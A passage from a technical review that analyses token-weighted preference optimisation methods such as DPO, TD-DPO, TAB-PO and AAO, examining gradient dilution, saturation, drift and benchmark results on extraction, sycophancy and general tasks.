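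Averaging over length is one such link. In the example, lengthening the responses from 20 to 210 tokens reduces the deciding word's weight from 1/20 to 1/210 of its weight under a summed loss. A larger $\beta$ can compensate for this on average, but not for differences in length between pairs. Outputs range from 35 to 1,140 tokens in PV-Miner and from 116 to 3,112 in SciERC, so under averaging a wrong label in the longest PV-Miner output would get about 1/33 of the weight it would get in the shortest.

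Fodeh and colleagues recommend averaging over tokens because long outputs otherwise contribute more to the total gradient by having more tokens. They divide by the total token weight, so formatting tokens with zero weight, as in the March version, also drop out of the divisor. If a fifth of the tokens carry a decision, each of those tokens then gets about five times the gradient it would under ordinary averaging, which can undo the dilution that averaging introduced.

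Averaging over length and weighting tokens had small effects that fit this account. On PV-Miner, averaging raised F1 by 1.1 points for text passages but only 0.2 for fine labels, which take up few tokens. Token weights without averaging raised F1 by 0.4 points for text passages and 1.5 for fine labels. On SciERC, averaging slightly lowered the score for recognising that two phrases refer to the same thing, while token weights raised it by 0.7 points.

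ConfPO also benefits from a smaller divisor. It averages over only the tokens it keeps, about 40% of each response at first, so each kept token gets 2.5 times the factor it would have under SimPO. The larger factor can't fully explain ConfPO's results, because the control with random tokens had the same divisor and did worse than SimPO.

Irrelevant words can also shrink the deciding words' part of the gradient through clipping. Many developers clip the gradient by scaling all of it down to a set limit when its length exceeds that limit. Suppose the deciding words contribute a length of 1 and the irrelevant words a length of 3 at a right angle to it, for a total of 3.16. With a limit of 1, clipping reduces the deciding words' part to 0.32, whereas it would have stayed at 1 without the irrelevant words.

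Yoon and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which, for each parameter, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the deciding words add a steady 1 to a parameter's gradient and the irrelevant words add fluctuations of typical size 3 around zero, the divisor is again 3.16 and the steady part shrinks to 0.32. With AdamW, the share claim therefore bears on the strength claim, provided that both kinds of words affect the same parameters.

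AdamW also takes a nearly full step on a parameter whose gradient is tiny but always has the same sign. Predictable words can therefore change the model more than the one-minus-probability rule implies, if their gradients are consistent across pairs. If the gradients vary in direction from pair to pair, their running average stays near zero and the words have little effect.

Clipping and AdamW both rescale the average gradient of a batch, which contained 128 pairs in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues. The irrelevant words in any one pair may well influence the scaling less than the other 127 pairs do. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Fodeh and colleagues measured how much of the scaling is due to irrelevant text in real training.

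### Saturation

Learning on irrelevant tokens can weaken the training signal for the deciding word through saturation, because the DPO loss scales every token's gradient by a shared factor that falls as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 40 earned entirely on irrelevant tokens reduces this factor from 0.05 to 0.0018. The deciding word then gets less than a twenty-fifth of its original weight in the gradient, even though the model may have learned nothing about it.

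In the long example, modest changes in each word's probability are enough to produce such a margin. Raising the probability of each of the 200 later words in the chosen response from 0.95 to 1 would add 10.3 to the margin. Lowering the probability of each of the same words in the rejected response from 0.95 to 0.82 would add the other 29.7.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism in terms of winning probabilities. It shows that, for a small step, a response's log-probability changes in proportion to the gap between its actual win rate and the win rate the model implies. A chosen response that appears in a single labelled pair has an observed win rate of 1, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.018 at a margin of 40.

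If people compare the same two responses many times and prefer one of them 88% of the time, the gap closes at a margin of about 20. If the irrelevant words supply all of that margin, the pair would on average contribute no gradient to the deciding word. The formula assumes that a training step can change one response's probability without affecting any other's. In a test with one pair, Kim and colleagues found that a step also made a response similar in meaning to the chosen one noticeably more probable, so the formula describes only part of a real step's effect.

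It is less certain that irrelevant words actually gain margins this large. In a plain gradient step, gradients at right angles to each other add to the margin in proportion to the square of their size, so small gradients matter even less. In the long example with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the differing tokens produce over 90% of the margin's initial growth if the 200 later words are all different, but less than 10% if they are all the same word with the same gap. Saturation on irrelevant text is therefore most plausible when that text is repetitive or uncertain, or when the optimiser enlarges small gradients.

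Saturation also affects one pair at a time. If "Not quite" appears in another pair with different words around it, the factor for that pair is still high and the phrase still gets a large gradient from it. Saturation then delays learning about the deciding words but doesn't prevent it. The delay is more serious in a small dataset, where each deciding phrase appears in few pairs.

### The shares reported for TAB-PO

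Fodeh and colleagues come closest to measuring dilution directly. They sort tokens into critical tokens (such as labels, text passages and links), formatting marks (such as brackets and commas) and other non-critical tokens (such as field names). Their heatmaps show how much of the gradient each type receives under different losses. They report that whole-response losses can give "substantial update mass" to formatting and other non-critical tokens, whereas TAB-PO concentrates the update on the critical ones.

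They do not state whether they computed these shares before or after subtracting the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's. The order matters a great deal for whole-response losses. In the short example, computing the shares before subtraction would count the nine-word prefix, which has no effect on a DPO update, and reduce the differing tokens' share from 55% to 39%. The distortion would be much worse for a pair where only the last record is wrong. Shares computed before subtraction would show how large the individual gradients are but overstate how much of the update reaches shared text.

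The subtraction matters less for TAB-PO's barrier, since the rejected response has no matching term to cancel it. Comparing gradients before the subtraction would overstate how much of DPO's gradient reaches irrelevant tokens, but would correctly describe the gradient that TAB-PO's barrier adds.

Fodeh and colleagues expect dilution because critical tokens, which carry the scored decisions, make up only 20.0% of tokens in PV-Miner and 13.4% in SciERC. But these percentages cover whole outputs, including any common prefix, and don't reflect the model's confidence in each token. Suppose critical tokens have an average probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.99. If each token's gradient size is measured as one minus its probability, the critical tokens would account for 91% of the total in PV-Miner and 86% in SciERC. If the rest had a probability of only 0.95, the critical tokens would still account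 for 67% and 55%.

Some critical tokens also have no effect on which output is better. If an output contains ten records and the rejected version has one wrong label, the labels of the other nine records are critical by this definition even though they are correct in both outputs. A loss could therefore direct nearly all of its gradient to critical tokens while most of it goes to labels that don't distinguish the two outputs. Measuring dilution of the preference itself would require subtracting one response's gradient from the other's, then comparing what remains at the differing tokens with what remains everywhere else.

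## What causes the drift

Much of the gradient may go to irrelevant text, but researchers disagree about whether this causes the drift. Lai and colleagues think it does, because DPO disturbs correct text along with the faulty phrase. Those who would rather protect the preferred response blame the relative loss, which doesn't keep the probability of any text high, however heavily that text is weighted. The two accounts predict different results when shared text is weighted differently in the chosen and rejected responses, as it is in two of TD-DPO's ablations.

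"Drift" can mean that preference training has changed the probability of the text that both responses in a pair share, the model's behaviour on the rest of the task it learned in fine-tuning, or its behaviour on unrelated prompts. A remedy for one of these changes may not help with the others.

### Changing the weights in one response or both

TD-DPO gives difference tokens a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5, but only in the rejected response. Lai and colleagues also trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B with these weights in both responses and another with them only in the chosen response. In a further version, masked DPO, shared tokens have zero weight in both responses. The table gives results on the 182 test items, with GPT-4.1 as the judge of sycophancy. Repetition is the percentage of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

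| Version | Weight of shared tokens (chosen / rejected) | Non-sycophancy rate | Repetition | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 58.24% | 0.98% | 9.5 |
| DPO | 1 / 1 | 86.81% | 4.13% | 17.8 |
| Both responses weighted | 0.5 / 0.5 | 90.11% | 1.41% | 11.0 |
| Rejected response weighted (TD-DPO) | 1 / 0.5 | 92.31% | 0.33% | 7.8 |
| Chosen response weighted | 0.5 / 1 | 80.77% | 5.28% | 17.2 |
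| Masked DPO | 0 / 0 | 87.91% | 0.45% | 9.3 |

Most differences in the non-sycophancy rate are too small to interpret. TD-DPO leads the version that weights both responses by four items, and masked DPO leads DPO by two. But TD-DPO and the version that weights only the chosen response differ by 21 items, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Repetition varies much more, from 0.33% to 5.28%, and is the better guide to drift here, though it may depend on a small number of answers. About 19 of DPO's 182 answers ran to 30 tokens or more, compared with four after SFT and one for TD-DPO.

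If spread-out updates cause the drift, repetition should fall as shared tokens lose weight. In three of the versions it does, falling from 4.13% with a weight of 1 in both responses to 1.41% with 0.5 and 0.45% with zero. The answers also shorten until they are about as long as the fine-tuned model's.

The version that weights only the chosen response doesn't fit this pattern. It halves the weight of shared tokens in the chosen response and leaves it at 1 in the rejected response, so shared text gets less weight than in DPO. Yet it had more repetition and a lower non-sycophancy rate, so the total weight on shared text cannot be the whole explanation. Lai and colleagues attribute the result to strong updates to the chosen response, which they say amplify the gradient on text that was already good, but these weights don't amplify the gradient on shared tokens in either response.

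### The push that remains on shared text

The balance between the two responses also matters, as the common prefix shows most clearly. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the weights of shared tokens in the chosen and rejected response. A token in the prefix follows identical text in both, so its change in log-probability $\rho_t$ is the same in both. It adds

$$a_w\,\rho_t - a_l\,\rho_t = (a_w - a_l)\,\rho_t$$

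to the margin. The token's part of the loss gradient is then

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta^*)\,(a_w - a_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the weighted margin. Apart from the factors in front, this is the gradient of ordinary SFT on that token. If $a_w$ is larger than $a_l$, training imitates the prefix. If it is smaller, training makes the prefix less probable. The net weight $a_w - a_l$ is zero in DPO, in masked DPO and when both responses have the same weights. It is +0.5 in TD-DPO and −0.5 when only the chosen response is weighted.

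After the first difference, a shared token has separate gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ in the two responses. Their weighted difference splits into two parts:

$$a_w g_w - a_l g_l = \frac{a_w + a_l}{2}\,(g_w - g_l) + \frac{a_w - a_l}{2}\,(g_w + g_l)$$

The first part, a contrast, makes the token more probable after the chosen text and less probable after the rejected text. The second part raises or lowers the token's probability after both texts, as imitation or its reverse would.

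| Version | Net weight in the common prefix | Contrast after the difference | Imitation after the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both responses weighted | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rejected response weighted (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Chosen response weighted | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Masked DPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two one-sided versions apply the same contrast to shared text but differ in the sign of the imitation term, and they had the least and the most repetition. Among the three versions without imitation, repetition falls as the contrast gets weaker. Both accounts therefore seem partly right. Updates to shared text appear to do some damage, and TD-DPO also benefits from a likelihood term implicit in its formula. This explanation is an inference from the formulas. Lai and colleagues present the one-sided weights as a way to spare the chosen response and do not calculate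 the net weight.

The version that weights both responses is a cleaner test of dilution than TD-DPO, because it reduces the weight of shared text without adding imitation. It removed nearly three quarters as much repetition as TD-DPO did. It was non-sycophantic on six more items than DPO, a difference that could be due to chance.

Measurements on the reference answers agree with the net weights. Lai and colleagues compared how far the three weighted versions had moved from the fine-tuned model on shared tokens. The version that weights only the chosen response moved furthest and TD-DPO least, with the two-sided version in between. All three moved by similar, small amounts on the difference tokens. If only the total weight on shared text mattered, the two-sided version should have moved least. However, TD-DPO has a likelihood term on the chosen responses, which favours it in a test that uses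 similar answers.

Shared text received enough gradient for its weight to matter. During TD-DPO training, shared tokens accounted for about 40% of the gradient in the chosen responses, which are not reweighted. In the rejected responses, where shared tokens have a weight of 0.5 and the others a weight of 2, the share was just over 20%, and would be about 50% without the weights. These shares are calculated for each response separately, so they include prefix gradients that would cancel in DPO.

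Two other changes could explain part of the improvement. All the weighted versions double the weight of some difference tokens, which makes the margin grow faster. With $\beta = 0.08$, the update for a pair has mostly faded once its margin reaches about 38. A difference token with a weight of 2 needs to change only half as much to add the same amount to the margin, so the updates may fade before the model has moved as far. A version that halved the weight of shared tokens but left difference tokens at 1 would help separate the two effects.

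The other possibility is that most of the damage comes from the token that ends the answer. The rejected responses in training are shorter on average than the chosen ones, so penalising the end of a rejected response teaches the model not to stop early. If the training code treats the end token as shared text, weighting only the chosen response makes the penalty for stopping twice as heavy as the reward. Masked DPO applies neither the penalty nor the reward, and its answers were about as long as the fine-tuned model's. This explanation would also fit the weakened end-token probabilities that Lai and colleagues found after DPO. A simple test would be to change only the end token's weight. If that stopped the repetition, the rest of the shared text would have contributed little to it.

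### Whole-response losses that drift less

If equal token weights were enough to cause drift, models trained with other whole-response losses should drift as DPO-trained models do. Lai and colleagues tested this on the trained task, using 100 real therapy dialogues with 1,989 turns. They measured repetition in the models' replies and the negative log-likelihood of the therapists' actual replies, which rises as a model assigns those replies lower probability. ORPO, one of the methods in the table, combines SFT on the chosen response with a preference term.

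| Method | Non-sycophancy rate | Repetition on the sycophancy test | Repetition in therapy dialogues | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.2% | 0.98% | 0.58% | 2.25 |
| ORPO | 70.3% | 0.50% | 0.41% | 2.27 |
| SimPO | 77.5% | 0.36% | 0.31% | 2.28 |
| CPO | 80.8% | 0.26% | 0.68% | 2.32 |
| SPPO | 84.6% | 0.87% | 1.17% | 2.41 |
| DPO | 86.8% | 4.13% | 4.34% | 2.71 |
| ConfPO | 70.3% | 1.08% | 0.57% | 2.32 |
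| OTPO | 90.1% | 1.93% | 1.37% | 3.55 |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 0.33% | 0.94% | 2.51 |

Equal token weights don't always cause drift. SimPO gives every token in a response the same weight, yet it repeated itself less than the fine-tuned model and stayed closer to that model than TD-DPO did. ORPO, CPO and SPPO also stayed closer than TD-DPO.

These methods may have drifted less because they learned less. Among the whole-response losses, the negative log-likelihood rises steadily with the non-sycophancy rate, and ORPO changed the model's behaviour relatively little. The value of $\beta$ used for SimPO may not suit it. A fair comparison would stop each method at the same non-sycophancy rate and then measure the drift.

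SPPO comes close to such a comparison. It avoided sycophancy on only four fewer items than DPO, but had about a fifth as much repetition on the same test. Its negative log-likelihood rose by 0.16, compared with 0.46 for DPO. Something specific to DPO's loss or settings must therefore contribute to the drift. CPO and ORPO both include a likelihood term for the chosen response, and their low drift supports the view that DPO drifts because it lacks direct support for that response. SimPO has no such term, but it divides by length, which may weaken the incentive to write longer answers.

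TD-DPO still seems better than DPO, because it learned at least as much and drifted less by most measures. It had almost no advantage on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning on a scale of 0 to 100. The score fell from 70.74 after SFT to 69.58 with DPO and 69.74 with TD-DPO. TD-DPO's replies were therefore about as similar to the therapists' as DPO's were, but TD-DPO avoided most of the repetition.

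The results for OTPO are some evidence that putting weight on shared text does harm. OTPO gives the most weight to content that both responses contain, and it ended with a higher negative log-likelihood than Qwen had before any training on therapy dialogues (3.55 against 3.36). Lai and colleagues also trained with each method on pairs made with and without the instruction to edit as little as possible. The instruction raised the average similarity of the pairs from 22.4% to 37.1%. With the more similar pairs, OTPO's repetition on the sycophancy test rose from 0.59% to 1.93%, while DPO's fell slightly, from 4.57% to 4.13%. OTPO's repetition probably rose because the closer pairs gave it more shared text to emphasise.

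The same experiment suggests that data matter much more for drift than the loss does, but the comparison may be unreliable. All eight preference methods had a negative log-likelihood between 1.0 and 1.2 lower with the minimal edits, whereas TD-DPO's advantage over DPO is only 0.2. The shift is suspiciously uniform, especially as the BERTScores barely changed, so Lai and colleagues may have calculated the two sets of values differently. The results for DPO without minimal edits also list identical lengths and repetition rates for both tests, which looks like a copying error.

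Liu and colleagues report that token weights can reverse likelihood displacement. When they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, the reward of the chosen summaries fell under DPO and rose under TIS-DPO. However, the TIS-DPO curve shows the weighted reward. Its rise means that the tokens with large weights gained probability, but the summaries as a whole may still have become less probable. For example, if one token with a weight of 3 gains 1 in log-probability and four tokens with a weight of 0.61 lose 1 each, the weighted sum rises by 0.56 while the response's log-probability falls by 3.

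### Ambiguous tokens and the squeezing effect

In the squeezing effect, penalising improbable text concentrates probability on the model's most probable tokens. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this effect to "ambiguous" tokens, which have an identical or similar counterpart in the other response.

Their method, AAO, compares the embeddings of the tokens, which are the vectors that represent them before the model takes context into account. Each token gets a score $S$ from 0 to 1 according to its closest match in the other response. Its weight is

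$$w = \begin{cases} (1 - S)^2 & \text{if } S > a \\ 1 & \text{if } b < S < a \\ 1 + S & \text{if } S < b \end{cases}$$

where a small network sets the thresholds $a$ and $b$ during training. An exact copy should have a score of 1 and therefore no weight, wherever it occurs. (The printed formula for $S$ would give every token a score of 1, because it divides by that token's own maximum. The description suggests scaling over all pairs of tokens.) In the apple example, AAO would drop the ten shared words and keep training on "Not quite" and "That's right", much as masked DPO does.

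The theoretical argument for AAO is weak. Li and colleagues show that when a token appears in similar contexts in both responses, its two gradients nearly cancel, and they conclude that this conflict holds back learning. But gradients that nearly cancel barely change the model's parameters, so removing both would make almost no difference. Shared tokens can cause drift only to the extent that their gradients don't cancel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tracked the gradients of ambiguous tokens during training.

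Li and colleagues' only evidence on squeezing is a figure comparing token probabilities after DPO and after AAO. The most probable token has a lower probability after DPO, and the entropy of the distribution is higher (5.97 against 5.62). They interpret this as squeezing by DPO. In Ren and Sutherland's account, however, squeezing makes the top token more probable and lowers the entropy. By that definition, the figure shows more squeezing after AAO than after DPO, so it does not support the claim that ambiguous tokens cause the effect.

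AAO's results are more convincing than its theory. Li and colleagues trained base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, and AAO beat DPO on every score for all four models. On the Llama base model, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 26.0% to 41.0%, and the share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 83.1% to 91.3%. Weighting tokens at random gave only 25.4% on Arena-Hard, so the choice of tokens seems to matter.

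The results still don't isolate the effect of shared tokens, because AAO adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the weighted representations of the two responses apart. The other raises the log-probability of the whole chosen response, as SFT does. AAO worked best with both terms. Like TD-DPO, it combines a smaller weight on shared text with support for the chosen response, and either could be responsible for the gains.

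### Measuring drift on unrelated prompts

The broadest complaint about background drift is that training on one preference changes the model's answers to unrelated questions. Lai and colleagues evaluated their models on the sycophancy test, on the therapy dialogues and, after separate training, on the multiple-choice questions in SAA. None of these evaluations shows whether a model trained on therapy pairs still answers ordinary requests as it did before training.

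Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, define a suitable measure for supervised fine-tuning, and it applies equally well to preference training. It requires a reference set $\mathcal{R}$ of prompts on which the model should not change:

$$D_{\mathcal{R}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{R}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

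Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. One can estimate the drift by sampling answers from that model and averaging how much their log-probability has fallen. The calculation resembles the diagnostics for TD-DPO, except that the prompts must be unrelated to the training data and the answers must come from the starting model.

The measure also gives an upper bound on new misbehaviour. Jung and colleagues show that, for any set of unwanted answers, the average increase in their probability is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathcal{R}}/2}$. A drift of 0.02 therefore allows an average increase of up to ten percentage points, and a drift of 0.0002 allows up to one.

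For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, the drift is approximately

$$D_{\mathcal{R}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly each direction of change affects answers to the reference prompts. With this formula, one can ask what removing the shared tokens' part of a DPO update would do. Let $d$ be the change due to difference tokens and $s$ the change due to shared tokens. Together they produce a drift of

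$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top F d + d^\top F s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^\top F s$$

Removing $s$ reduces the drift only if the last two terms have a positive sum. Suppose $F$ is the identity matrix and $d = (1, 0)$. If $s = (0, 1)$, removing it cuts the drift from 1 to 0.5. If $s = (-0.5, 0)$, the shared tokens were partly offsetting the effect of the other tokens, and removing them raises the drift from 0.125 to 0.5. Token weights could therefore increase drift on unrelated prompts even if they reduce it within the pairs, and only measurement can settle which happens in practice.

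The amount of drift does not show what a model has lost. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, use the same measure and argue that, for a given amount of drift, the direction of the change determines how much a task improves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions with final answers but no reasoning. Drift grew throughout training, while the model's average reasoning score first fell and never rose much above its starting point. When they trained only selected layers on the same kind of data, they found several settings that improved the target task and preserved reasoning and general abilities. These experiments used no rejected responses, so drift on other tasks can occur without a relative loss or a push against bad answers.

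Token-weighting methods may even aim for more drift on some tokens. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) argue that only some tokens need to stay close to the reference model, so others can move further away. When they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, SparsePO's learned masks allowed a much larger KL divergence than DPO, with little or no loss of reward. MaPO, a variant with masks derived from the reference model's internal activations, achieved higher reward than DPO at moderate divergence. Both results concern drift on the trained task.

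### Results on general benchmarks

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning test indirectly for unrelated drift. They do not detect changes in style and behaviour, but they show whether preference training has damaged abilities that the preference pairs did not target. Christopoulou and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B on HH-RLHF and tested it on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of public benchmarks. The last column gives the share of prompts in IFEval, one of these benchmarks, on which the model followed every instruction.

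| Method | Average score | IFEval, whole prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.22 | 14.97 |
| DPO | 5.74 | 10.54 |
| SimPO | 5.45 | 9.24 |
| DPO-Positive | 5.62 | 9.06 |
| TDPO, first version | 5.71 | 9.98 |
| TDPO, second version | 5.32 | 8.32 |
| MaPO | 6.45 | 12.57 |
| SparsePO, one mask for reward and penalty | 6.65 | 12.38 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 6.25 | 11.28 |

Every preference method lowered the average score. The token masks lowered it least, with a drop between a third and three fifths smaller than DPO's. DPO-Positive, which protects the chosen response, lowered it slightly more than DPO did. On this test, weighting tokens preserved general ability better than supporting the chosen response did.

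The model is too weak for this to be strong evidence. Its scores on the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were close to zero even before preference training, and the two IFEval scores accounted for 86% of the drop in the average score under DPO. The masks also set many weights to zero, which probably makes the whole update smaller. A uniform reduction in the weights, like the one tested in *GAW-PO*, might have preserved as much performance.

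In programming, the masks brought no such benefit. Christopoulou and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on problems from MBPP and also tested it on a second set, HumanEval. All the preference methods improved on the starting model, and DPO did best on HumanEval, solving 46.3% of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. The masked versions solved between 42.1% and 44.5%. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that almost any token in a program can determine whether it runs, so there are few to ignore.

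General scores also change little with TIS-DPO. On LLaMA2-7B, its best version made answers to harmful requests much safer than DPO did, but Liu and colleagues found only small gains over DPO on MT-Bench, from 4.1 to 4.3 with PKU-SafeRLHF and from 4.2 to 4.5 with HH-RLHF. The version with contrasting prompts scored 4.1 with both datasets, no better than DPO. The best version therefore improved safety without making conversation worse than DPO did. Without MT-Bench scores from before preference training, it is unclear whether DPO had done any damage for the weights to prevent.

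Preference training doesn't always reduce general ability. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of TBPO, DPO trained on UltraFeedback raised the average score on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks for both models, and TIS-DPO added less than a point. The contrast with Pythia may come from the preference data as well as model size, since UltraFeedback covers a wide range of instructions and HH-RLHF consists of conversations about helpfulness and harm. An experiment that varied the data and the token weights separately, with the same model and reference prompts, could show which has the larger effect on unrelated behaviour.

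## Whether token weights beat simpler remedies

Token weights require extra work, such as a text comparison, an estimator or at least more settings to tune. They are worthwhile only if they improve on simpler changes, such as an added likelihood term, better pairs, shorter responses or a better value of $\beta$. A group that introduces a weighting method has more reason to tune it than to tune competing methods, so tests by other groups are usually more informative. However, those tests can underestimate a method by running it with unsuitable settings.

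### Token-level losses on structured records

Fodeh and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, including several losses developed by others. They trained six models with each loss on two extraction tasks and averaged the results over three random seeds. Two of the losses act on individual tokens. TDPO restrains drift along the rejected response, and TI-DPO weights tokens partly by the size of their input gradients. DPO-Positive instead discourages a fall in the likelihood of the whole chosen response.

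The table shows each method's F1 minus DPO's, averaged over six models (five for the entity types row).

| Task and measure | TDPO | TI-DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-Miner, broad labels | −0.7 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +5.1 |
| PV-Miner, fine labels | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +5.9 |
| PV-Miner, text passages | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| SciERC, entity types | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
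| SciERC, relations | +0.1 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +7.3 |
| SciERC, text passages | −0.2 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +3.3 |
| SciERC, coreference | −0.1 | −2.2 | +0.6 | +8.6 |

TDPO scored higher than DPO in 13 of the 41 comparisons behind these averages, and TI-DPO did in 21. TI-DPO's small gain on PV-Miner came mostly from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Neither method reliably improved on DPO, but neither was designed for pairs that share nearly all their text.

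DPO itself had improved little on SFT alone. Its average score was the same on PV-Miner and 0.7 points higher on SciERC.

TAB-PO beat DPO in 39 of the 41 comparisons, by an average of 3.8 points on PV-Miner and 5.2 on SciERC. Its loss is DPO's plus a likelihood term on uncertain tokens, so the gain should come from that term. DPO-Positive also supports the chosen response but gained only 0.2 and 0.5 points, perhaps because its support ends sooner. Its extra term vanishes once the chosen response is as probable as it was under the reference model, while TAB-PO's term acts on a token until its probability passes 0.87, even if it was never that high before.

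TAB-PO may therefore be teaching the model what SFT had not finished teaching, as well as preserving what the model had already learned. The smallest Qwen model fits this explanation. After SFT it scored only 67.5 for text passages on SciERC, while the other models scored between 81 and 86. TAB-PO raised its score to 83.1. Without this model, TAB-PO's average lead over DPO on SciERC falls from 5.2 to 4.0 points. A baseline that continued SFT on the same correct records, with no rejected outputs, would show how much of the remaining lead depends on preferences.

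It is also unclear how much the choice of tokens matters. Raising the threshold from 0.87 to 0.95 brought more tokens into the likelihood term but hardly changed the average score on PV-Miner. DPO plus ordinary SFT on the whole chosen response might do nearly as well.

The settings used for the competing methods are another concern. IPO, a whole-response loss that aims for a fixed margin, scored 12.8 for broad labels on PV-Miner with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 79.1 after SFT. On SciERC, IPO stayed within a point of SFT with the same model, so its settings were probably unsuitable for PV-Miner. Less obvious problems of the same kind may have held back other methods.

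Fodeh and colleagues also report that their 70-billion-parameter model beats the best proprietary models on all four SciERC measures. This is weak evidence about preference losses, because the model was already ahead on all four after SFT alone. For coreference, it scored 49.6 after SFT and 60.8 after TAB-PO, compared with 44.5 for the best proprietary model.

### Gains in the original papers and in other tests

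Four token-level methods have results both from their inventors and from other groups. The table shows each method's lead over its baseline, in points. The therapy figures use GPT-4.1's verdicts on the three base models.

| Method and baseline | Inventors' tests | Other groups' tests |
|---|---|---|
| ConfPO against SimPO | +0.3 to +2.1 (AlpacaEval, adjusted for length) | −12.1 to −7.1 (therapy sycophancy); +2.3 (multiple choice) |
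| OTPO against DPO | +0.5 to +5.3 (AlpacaEval, adjusted for length) | 0.0 to +3.3 (therapy sycophancy); −1.5 (multiple choice) |
| TDPO against DPO | +7.9 (alignment accuracy on HH-RLHF) | −0.7 and −0.1 (PV-Miner and SciERC); −0.9 and +1.7 (knowledge and reasoning) |
| TIS-DPO against DPO | +17.5 to +35.9 (safe answers) | +0.4 and +0.6 (knowledge and reasoning) |

The tasks differ within each row, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable, and the outside results do not refute the original ones. For instance, TIS-DPO made answers safer in tests where its weights came from safety preferences, and no outside study in the table repeated those tests. But the outside results do suggest that a gain on one kind of data is a poor predictor of the gain on another.

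ConfPO's result is the most surprising, because it scores below SimPO even though its loss differs from SimPO's only in leaving out probable tokens. The $\beta$ of 0.08 was probably too small for both methods, so it does not obviously explain why ConfPO did worse.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the tokens ConfPO selects with the tokens that differ between the two responses. Difference tokens had an average probability of 0.39 and shared tokens 0.61, so low probability is some indication that a token differs. But a tenth of the difference tokens had a probability of at least 0.93, and ConfPO would rarely train on those. ConfPO's selection matched the difference tokens with an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a random selection of the same size.

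That comparison is less damaging than it looks. If 60% of the tokens differ and a method picks 60% of the tokens at random, its expected F1 is about 0.6. The training pairs for the therapy task differ in more than half their text, so any selection rule has little room to improve on random selection. Lai and colleagues also treat every differing token as relevant to sycophancy, although some surely aren't.

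### Pairs with fewer irrelevant differences

Developers can also keep the same loss and change the preference pairs so that the two responses have fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* did this by lightly revising one response to produce the other.

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* has GPT-4 rewrite only the bad parts of the rejected response, using the chosen response as a guide. The rewritten text then replaces the chosen response. Because it keeps the style and structure of the rejected response, the model has to change less to produce it than to produce the original chosen response.

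BMC combines the edited pairs with token weights that favour the differences between the two responses in each pair. For question answering and mathematics, the rejected responses came from the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model, and the original chosen responses were the reference solutions. For general instructions, both came from language models of varying quality. BMC beat DPO by up to 3.8 points on question answering and up to 6.4 on AlpacaEval, but these gains come from the edits and the weights together, so they cannot be attributed to either one alone.

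When pairs are edited, the editor may add knowledge as well as remove irrelevant differences. This is less of a concern for question answering and mathematics, where the original chosen response was already a reference solution. For general instructions, GPT-4 may have written a better answer than either original response.

The therapy data allow a cleaner comparison, since Lai and colleagues trained with and without the minimal-edit instruction. GPT-4.1 wrote the missing response in both cases. The table gives the number of test items, out of 182, on which GPT-4.1 found no sycophancy.

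| Loss | Free rewriting | Minimal edits |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 153 | 158 |
| TD-DPO | 160 | 168 |

Minimal edits alone gained five items, token weights alone gained seven, and the two together gained fifteen, three more than the separate gains combined. The weights and the edits may reinforce each other, as Lai and colleagues argue, but the extra three items could easily be due to chance. So could the two-item difference between TD-DPO on freely rewritten pairs and DPO on minimal edits. On this evidence, minimal edits and token weights are about equally useful.

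All eight preference methods did worse without the instruction, with drops ranging from 1.1 points for OTPO to 4.95 for CPO. CPO, which uses no token weights, dropped slightly more than TD-DPO, which fell by 4.4 points. The eight results are not independent evidence, because the methods all trained on the same two sets of pairs and answered the same questions. Still, they show that minimal edits can help without any change to the loss function.

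Similarity may not be the only reason. With free rewriting, chosen responses were on average 7.6 characters longer than rejected ones (22.8 versus 15.2). Minimal edits reduced the gap to 3.5, so the model also had less opportunity to learn that longer answers are better. Even the free rewrites started from the other response and kept some of its wording, so moving from independent samples to minimal edits could have a larger effect.

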